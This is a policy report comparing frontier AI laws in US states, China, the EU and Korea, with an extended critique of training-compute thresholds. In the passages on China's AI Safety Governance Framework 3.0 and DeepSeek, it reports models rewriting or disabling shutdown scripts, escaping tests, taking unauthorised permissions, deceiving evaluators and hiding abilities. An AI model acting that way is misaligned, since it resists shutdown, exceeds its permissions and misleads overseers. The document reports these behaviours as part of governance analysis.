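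The audit covers compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and statements about risk, but not the separate section on incident reporting. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer did what it said it would do and had adequate internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe or whether the developer's risk thresholds are sensible.

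CCIA argued in 2025, during the debate over the RAISE Act, that compulsory audits would impose inflexible costs without making anyone safer, and pointed out that the EU's Code of Practice lets developers use internal assessments in some circumstances. The cost objection is weak for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The safety objection is stronger, because a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every audit. But without an audit, the state would have to rely on whistleblowers or the company's own account to find out that the company had broken its framework.

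### Penalties that miss the smaller developers

The three laws impose duties on every frontier developer but civil penalties only on large ones. Each law's penalty section applies to a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or ignores its own framework. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law but faces none of the penalties in the table above.

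Other laws might fill part of the gap, since New York and Illinois both say that their acts do not replace existing duties. A startup that lied to customers about its safety could still face a consumer protection case. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect employees who report violations of the frontier law. However, there is no penalty for failing to report an incident to the state, so a startup's main legal reason to report one is the statutory duty itself.

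The penalties for large developers are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The EU's fines for breaking its model rules can be many times larger.

### A rich company and a startup

Two companies show how the definitions work together. The first has $20 billion in annual revenue and has trained one general-purpose model with 9 × 10^25 operations. The second has $50 million in revenue, no rich parent company, and a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

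The rich company has no duties in any of the three states, because its revenue matters only once it has a frontier model, and its model is a tenth below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If it later uses 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and it immediately becomes a large frontier developer, with all the duties that apply at that date. The company therefore has a reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25, at least if the extra training would bring only a modest improvement.

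The startup is a frontier developer in all three states. It must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to assess those risks, so its report can be accurate and complete even if it omits whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The startup is also exempt from the framework, quarterly summary, disclosure statement and audit requirements. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought control of it, the startup would become a large frontier developer even if its model didn't change.

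| Law | Rich company, 9 × 10^25 | Startup, 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | No duties | Lighter duties, with no civil penalty under the frontier laws |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| Korea's safety duties | None | Yes, if the model is state-of-the-art and its risks are broad enough |

The state laws are therefore strictest on companies that have high revenue and train models above the compute threshold, as the best-known American developers do. They are weakest on a well-funded startup that crosses the threshold but has few customers. That gap may be tolerable while few startups can afford such a training run, but it will widen as compute gets cheaper.

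### Changing the definitions

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition can burden fairly harmless models. A fixed numerical threshold will tend to have this effect as more developers pass it, even if their models are far behind the best.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. New York's office will include any recommended changes in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency will do so from 2029. These bodies can only advise, because the legislatures wrote the 10^26 and $500 million figures into the statutes. Unlike the EU's threshold, these figures can change only through a new law in each state.

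## How Chinese rules classify AI services

China had no general AI law in early December 2026, and none of its binding rules on AI services sets a threshold of training compute or model capability. Requirements depend instead on whether a service reaches the public and could influence public opinion or collective action. A modest chatbot open to everyone can therefore need more official clearance than a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations but used only by its developer's staff.

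### Plans for a general law

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. The day before, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. The legislature adopted several laws on 6 November, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists none on AI.

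Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* says that the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both included AI legislation, but no official draft is public. The legal directory Chambers describes a move away from a single AI law, while MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the cabinet has called for faster work on one. The planning agency's promise suggests that a single law has regained favour. Chinese laws usually go through three readings, so an AI law is unlikely to take effect soon.

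Until then, the binding rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, often acting with other ministries. China also introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, but these don't determine which services need clearance within China.

### Services that can shape opinion

Chinese rules single out services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the police ministry issued in 2018, before generative AI was a concern. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos and live streaming, as well as any other online service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take particular actions.

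The same phrase determines who must file under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2023 rules on deep synthesis and the 2023 measures on generative AI. A video app that chooses what people watch next fits it easily. A chatbot is a less obvious fit because each user talks to it alone, but regulators have generally treated chatbots open to the public as covered.

The generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover research or purely internal use. A foreign developer must either go through the Chinese procedures or stay out of the market.

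When a Chinese AI rule sets a numerical threshold, it may be based on the number of users. The rules on AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user, require a provider to do a security assessment when it launches the service or makes major technical changes. According to a University of Cologne blog, the provider must also do one when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The danger is emotional dependence, which a small model can cause as well as a large one. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version of these rules also bans virtual partners for minors.

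### Assessment, algorithm filing and model filing

A company that launches a public chatbot in China goes through three procedures, which overlap.

The 2018 rules require a security assessment before a covered service goes online or adds a covered function. A company must repeat the assessment if new technology changes the service substantially, if user numbers rise sharply, or if illegal content spreads because existing controls have failed. The company can do the assessment itself or hire a firm. The assessment checks, among other things, whether the company has a responsible security manager, verifies users' identities, keeps logs, blocks illegal content and can help the authorities when they ask. The company then submits a report online to the local cyberspace and police authorities, who can inspect it.

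Within ten working days of starting the service, the company must file its algorithm through an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The filing gives the type of algorithm, where it is used and a self-assessment report. There are five types, including algorithms that generate content, rank items or dispatch workers such as delivery riders. If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display on its website or app. The CAC published its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms, and the lists now include thousands. The fine for breaking the filing rule is at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), so an order to suspend the service matters much more to a large company.

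The 2023 measures mention only the first two procedures, but the CAC created a separate, more demanding one, the generative AI filing, for the models behind public services. The company applies to its provincial cyberspace office with a safety self-assessment, its rules for the people who label training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials check the documents and test the model themselves by asking it questions. The provincial office then sends the application to the CAC for a decision.

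A company that builds its service on another company's filed model can usually complete a shorter registration with the provincial office. At the end of 2024, the CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones. The number of filed services reached 439 by the end of June 2025 and has kept growing.

Despite its name, the generative AI filing works more like a licence than a notice to the regulator, because a company that fails it cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the Chinese public. The algorithm filing is roughly a notice, since the company files after launch.

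### What the tests measure

The national standard on generative AI security, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but companies use it to prepare their applications. It developed from a technical document of February 2024, known as TC260-003, which set these minimum results:

| Item | Minimum in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| Source of training data | Discard the source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful |
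| Training data | People check at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must pass |
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000 |
| Test questions | At least 2,000, covering 31 listed risks |
| Answers | People check at least 1,000, and at least 90% must be acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 in the set, with at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 in the set, with no more than 5% refused |

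A chatbot fails if it refuses only 470 of the 500 questions it must refuse, because 94% is below the minimum. It also fails if it refuses everything, because the test includes harmless questions it should answer. Some of these are about Chinese history, politics and culture, so a company cannot pass just by making its model avoid China as a subject.

Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The list has no separate entry for help with weapons or cyberattacks, though some such requests would fall under terrorism or other illegal content.

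The tests also measure how a model responds to prompts rather than what it is able to do. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to would pass. Under the EU's rules, the same refusal would not affect whether the model counts as having systemic risk.

The 2024 document also asked companies to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice. The final national standards concentrate on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI.

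### Labels and Article 20

The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to AI-generated content whatever model produced it. A provider must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check the metadata for the hidden label. They mark a post as AI-generated if they find it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only other traces of AI generation.

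A provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), labelling was one of the main reasons enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026.

An amendment effective 1 January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It puts no detailed duties on companies, as Legal 500 notes. It matters because it gives regulators a statutory basis for more specific rules, which could cover dangerous capabilities.

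### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official account of AI risk in China is in a document with no binding force. The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025 and divides risks into three classes:

- inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, such as false answers, bias and poisoned training data;
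- application risks, which come from how people use it, such as cyberattacks and fraud;
- derivative risks, which are wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and the possible loss of human control.

Version 2.0 treats weapons as an application risk. It warns that models trained on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile science could give that knowledge to extremists. It discusses loss of control as a longer-term possibility, in which AI obtains resources on its own, copies itself and competes with people for power. It also adds preventing loss of control to its basic principles.

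An appendix to the framework grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the setting in which the AI works, how capable and autonomous it is, and how many people use it. A model would rank low if it translated restaurant menus and much higher if it ran part of a power grid. The grading combines a use-based test like Korea's with a capability test like the EU's, but it has no compute threshold and is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment reads it as a rubric for sector regulators to adapt and thinks the document may preview future standards.

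Version 2.0 also recommends more than 30 measures for different stages of an AI system's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and deployers should check outside tools for security flaws.

TC260 replaced it on 14 September 2026 with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which keeps the three classes and three grading factors but treats dangerous behaviour as a much nearer risk. Among the risks of the models themselves, it lists that they may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and models that broke out of tests into real outside systems. A new section covers agents that launch a cyberattack on their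 own in pursuit of a legitimate task, and a long appendix covers managing agents in general.

Version 3.0 calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk but does not require developers to test for it. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged part of this gap, saying that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

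Views inside the Chinese system differ on how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. According to AI Safety in China's coverage of its report, one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

### Scholars' drafts and "critical AI"

Several groups of law professors have written model AI laws. The best known, published in March 2024 by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues, has a category called "critical AI". It covers AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use. Developers and providers of critical AI would have heavier safety duties.

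This would bring a compute test into Chinese law for the first time. It would also cover in one category what Korea splits into high-impact and high-performance AI, so a hospital's triage tool and a frontier model would be classified together even though their risks have little in common. The draft left the authorities to set the compute threshold.

Another expert draft, updated in 2025, added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews, AI Safety in China reported. Scholars at Nanjing University have since produced a third model law, and a version from Zhejiang University followed in October 2026. None of these drafts has legal force, but some of their writers advise the government, so an official draft may well borrow from them.

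China already has one rule that applies to AI before release. Since December 2023, research institutions and companies have had to obtain an ethics review for sensitive research. Some kinds also need a second review by outside experts, including the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health. The public opinion category repeats the trigger for filing. The autonomous systems category comes closer to a test of dangerous capability, but it depends on the intended setting, which a general-purpose model does not have.

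### What the laboratories promise

Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory together wrote a more detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with "red lines" for risks that no developer should accept.

DeepSeek, best known for publishing its models' weights, drew on those red lines in a policy of 3 December 2026 that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the policy defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Before a release, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

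DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each of the four risks, as Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains:

| Tier | Ability in that risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the normal safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
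| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin from the red lines, and the committee's approval |

Like the EU's high-impact capabilities, these tiers shift as the best models improve. If a competitor publishes a stronger open model, DeepSeek's candidate could drop from L2 to L1 without any change in what it can do. The reasoning is that a model adds little danger if people can already download a more dangerous one. But if several developers apply this reasoning, each new release could raise the level that counts as normal for the next.

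The policy is stronger than the government's tests in one respect, because DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the filters that protect its online service. People who download the weights do not get those filters. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

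DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but only employees vote on releases. Liu doubts that such voluntary promises will always hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Chinese law gives the authorities no specific power to punish DeepSeek for breaking its own framework, whereas California, New York and Illinois can punish large frontier developers for breaking theirs.

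### Do the rules reach frontier risks?

Critics regard the system as content control, and the tests strongly support that view. They check whether a model says forbidden things, mostly leave out what it could do if someone removed its refusals, and apply equally to a weak chatbot and a very capable one. AI Safety in China found that China's standard on responding to AI emergencies also barely mentions frontier risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* urges China to pass binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53, and argues that Chinese frontier companies are worse on safety and transparency than even xAI.

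The other view is based on Chinese officials' power to decide whether a service opens. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer publishes its documents and can release the model without official approval. The European Commission can restrict a model but does not approve models before launch either. The CAC sees a company's test results and keyword lists in advance, questions the model, and can stop the service from opening. It could add questions about pathogens or malware to the next round of tests. The state can also intervene in other ways. It blocked the foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, and ordered the companies to unwind the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

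That power matters for safety only if officials use it to look for dangerous capabilities, and there is little sign so far that they routinely do. The benchmark that Chinese authorities began building in July 2026 addresses data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). According to a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the new plan favours "trigger-based regulation", in which the state lets a technology develop and steps in quickly once a concrete risk appears. This may work for a faulty delivery algorithm, which the regulator can order a company to correct. It works badly for open-weight models, because even though the CAC can close a chatbot, it cannot recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

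## Training compute as a measure of danger

The EU, Korea and the three American states start with training compute when deciding which models to cover, because regulators cannot directly measure early on how much harm a model could do. Chinese regulators do not consider training compute when deciding which chatbots to examine.

### The argument for compute thresholds

The argument has three premises:

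- Training compute tracks capability, so a model trained with more operations can generally do more.
- Capability tracks danger, so a model that can do more can also do more harm.
- A developer can know the compute before it releases a model, and even before it starts training.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute as a measure of danger. It first argues that more compute tends to produce more capable models, based on scaling laws, which are regularities observed across many training runs. As compute grows, a model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls predictably, and a lower loss tends to mean better performance on practical tasks. The paper then argues that more capable models are more dangerous because they give more help to people who misuse them, and because more people come to rely on them, so their failures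 matter more.

The third premise is that developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they have test results or user numbers. Large runs need tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan them carefully in advance. A developer can therefore protect the model's weights from theft while training is still under way.

Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That fits 10^26 better than the EU's threshold of 10^25, because developers announced about two models a month above that level during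 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

Even Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The higher number comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024, so the order was aimed at future models.

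EU negotiators were drafting their own rules for advanced models at about the same time and used Biden's order as a benchmark, according to CSIS. They set their threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's, which covered existing models such as GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the US state laws use its threshold.

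Experiments have not shown that danger begins at either number. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found nothing in machine learning research to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 mostly defended the 10^26 figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

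According to Heim and Koessler, the EU's threshold covered models at the frontier in 2024, while the American threshold covered only models beyond it. The largest known training run is now xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the EU's threshold and five times the American one. The thresholds have not changed, but the EU's rules now also cover models well behind the frontier, and the American laws now cover models at the frontier.

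### Working out a model's training compute

For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the compute of pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

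Take a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The result is above the EU threshold and below the American one. Chip speeds give a rough check on it. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at full speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the run would take 10,000 chips nine and a half weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

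For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active ones. A model with 2 × 10^12 parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token would also come to 1.8 × 10^25.

Suppose the developer then continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. If this takes 9 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.08 × 10^26. That exceeds the American threshold of 10^26, so the developer becomes a frontier developer without a new pre-training run.

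Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models that they knew of. Under that advice, the model in the example would stay at 1.8 × 10^25. But Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of the total, and that many expected the share to rise. The 83% share in the example is far higher, but it illustrates why legislators were right to count later training.

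### How many models exceed each line

In May 2026 CSIS used Epoch AI's data to count three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. No later count for both thresholds appears to be public.

All three of the largest models came out in 2025, so the count probably reflects what outsiders can estimate more than what developers have trained since. Anthropic has no model among the three, yet it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 1% of that. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about thirty notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of ten to eighty.

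The counts rest mostly on estimates, because developers rarely disclose their compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were above 10^25, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It rated its evidence as follows:

| Epoch AI's confidence label | Models on the 2025 list |
|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 |
| Low-precision | 14 |
| Speculative | 10, of which 8 have no numerical estimate |

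Inflection-2 was the only model on the list for which Epoch cited a total announced by the developer. CSIS counted about eighteen models, fewer than this earlier list contains, perhaps because it left out the weakest estimates.

Whether a model meets a threshold can also depend on which estimate is used. The 2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, but Epoch's later estimate, which Park cites, is 3.8 × 10^26, above it. Epoch guessed 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was possible.

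When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch can estimate a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

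Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch data from late November 2026, gives margins of error of a factor of 3 for "confident" compute estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. A model with a "likely" estimate of 4 × 10^25 could therefore be below both thresholds or above both.

### Compute and capability

If Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores to within a factor of about two, compute and scores must be closely related, which supports the first premise. But Epoch excluded less efficient models when it worked out this relationship, and it did not use the method on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. The premise is weakest for these two kinds of model.

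Better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year to reach the same capability. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations in 2026 can be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, but the EU presumes neither to have high-impact capabilities because both fall below its threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler argue that this gradual progress is not a loophole. A developer that uses the same methods but cuts compute to avoid the law gets a weaker model.

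Reasoning models, which do better the longer they can work on a question, are harder to judge by training compute. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Extra computation during use can substitute for some training, and no threshold counts it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 a few months later. Epoch thinks these mini models probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, which would put them below even the EU's threshold.

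GPT-4.5 used several times more training compute than GPT-4 but disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, although the article argues that the race to scale up pre-training is not over. Spending on hardware is also shifting towards running models. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

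Heim and Koessler had expected such techniques to help as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They thought large models would often gain more, so small ones would not skip whole generations. The mini models weaken that argument, at least for coding, the skill that matters most for cyberattacks.

Distillation also makes training compute a less reliable measure of danger, since a distilled model can be very capable with little training compute of its own. CSIS thinks New York's legislators probably dropped their clause on distilled models because they realised it would miss small, powerful models made with other techniques.

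The best legal answer to all of these cases is designation. The European Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute. The American states have no comparable power. An early draft of California's SB 53 required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller or less advanced developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators removed the requirement. Even with it, covering those developers would have required a new law.

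### Capability and danger

Governor Newsom made the best-known objection to rules based on model size when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Biology models are the clearest example of smaller, specialised models that raise concern. Tools that predict protein structure generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, and the quality of their data matters more. Epoch searched in mid-2025 for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none in biology. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and by July 2024 one model had probably crossed it. The EU, Korea, California, New York and Illinois have no separate threshold for biology models.

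Newsom's objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. The law covers only models designed for general output and trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a specialised biology model meets neither condition. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a separate compute threshold for biology models would work, because there is little evidence of scaling laws in biology and a threshold low enough to matter could cover many laboratories.

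Danger also depends on who has the model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of a large increase in its capabilities. The restriction reduced the danger without changing what the model could do. Korea's safety duties have extra conditions concerning the breadth and seriousness of a system's risks, which allow for such differences in a way that a compute figure alone cannot.

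A system can split a task among hundreds of copies of a small model working in parallel, but a compute threshold treats them the same as a single copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a team of agents is less dangerous than a single large model. They also imagine a developer with two models, a highly skilled agent with no access to dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has learned that data. The two could be alarming together even if neither is alone.

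Heim and Koessler partly answer this by asking evaluators to test a model with its enhancements. But the duty to test would still begin only if one of the models exceeded the threshold.

### Knowing the figure in advance

The third premise has held up best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's expert group, compares several possible measures. It notes that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can test for dangerous abilities only after development and learn a model's effect on society only after release. Rules on how a developer handles training data would make little sense if the developer learned that they applied only after putting the model on sale.

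Still, the figure is less clear than it was when developers did nearly all their training in one run. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions a law has to answer. If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count? If a model keeps learning after release, does every conversation add to its training compute? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, should a small model built on that design be covered too?

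The EU's guidelines settle some questions about what counts as training compute. They include compute used to generate synthetic data and exclude failed experiments. The American statutes leave more to interpretation, so two states with the same threshold could in principle reach different totals for the same model. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the method that gives the lowest total.

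Outsiders also need a way to check how much computing power went into training. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier AI policy in New York, that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Heim and Koessler suggest that companies that rent out computing power could confirm a developer's total without seeing the model or its data. None of the three American frontier laws requires this.

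### A first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, and argue that it should only decide which models need closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, and that capability and risk thresholds have separate functions. Bommasani and colleagues likewise conclude that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as an easily applied initial screen.

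Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Under their approach, a model that exceeds the compute threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. The American laws fit this approach well for a startup, which owes little more than a short report and notice of incidents. The EU attaches heavier duties to a lower threshold, but it lets the developer argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

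Using a compute threshold as a filter works for harmless models above it, because a closer look takes little effort and scrutiny can end there. But nobody examines dangerous models below the threshold, so the case for a filter depends on how many of them exist. The mini reasoning models suggest that there are more than supporters assumed in 2024.

### Moving the threshold

Legislators could respond by changing the threshold, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. The growing number of covered models is a reason to raise it. Epoch's median projection is more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, and even its conservative scenario has 61.

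Falling prices could let many more companies afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028.

If dangerous abilities come to require less training compute, a compute threshold must be lowered to keep covering them, which also brings more developers under the law. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want laws that let governments change both the threshold and the measure it uses. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can amend the threshold and add other benchmarks and indicators without new legislation.

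### Testing capabilities directly

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software. Such tests would measure something much closer to the harm than training compute does, and the decision on Mythos shows that a developer can act on such evidence.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have two objections. The first is that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers still disagree about which results should cause alarm. The second is that developers have a reason not to run a test if a bad result brings new legal duties, and the public currently relies on the large developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

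Bommasani and colleagues are more hopeful about thresholds based on risk evaluations, but they say it is not yet clear which evaluations are reliable enough. If the law required every developer above a compute threshold to run tests, developers would have less incentive to avoid testing, because the duty to test would no longer depend on the result. This is one reason to keep compute in the law even where capability tests determine the safeguards.

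### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger, which they call entity-based regulation. The law would cover a company because of what it spends, not because of any particular model. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research and development of broadly capable AI. (Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.)

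A trigger based on a company's research budget avoids several of the problems with training compute. The rules would cover a company's mini models, teams of agents and internal tools, as well as risks unrelated to model size, such as theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee. Regulators would not need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Research budgets also change more slowly than training methods, so legislators would have to revise the trigger less often.

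A spending trigger also covers companies that the states' revenue test misses, such as a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on AI research but earns only $100 million.

A company could try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that very few firms could plausibly attempt this without being noticed.

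Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed test of AI spending has more trouble with capable developers that spend less. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. They also worry that such thresholds would cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test of AI spending largely avoids the second problem but not the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier.

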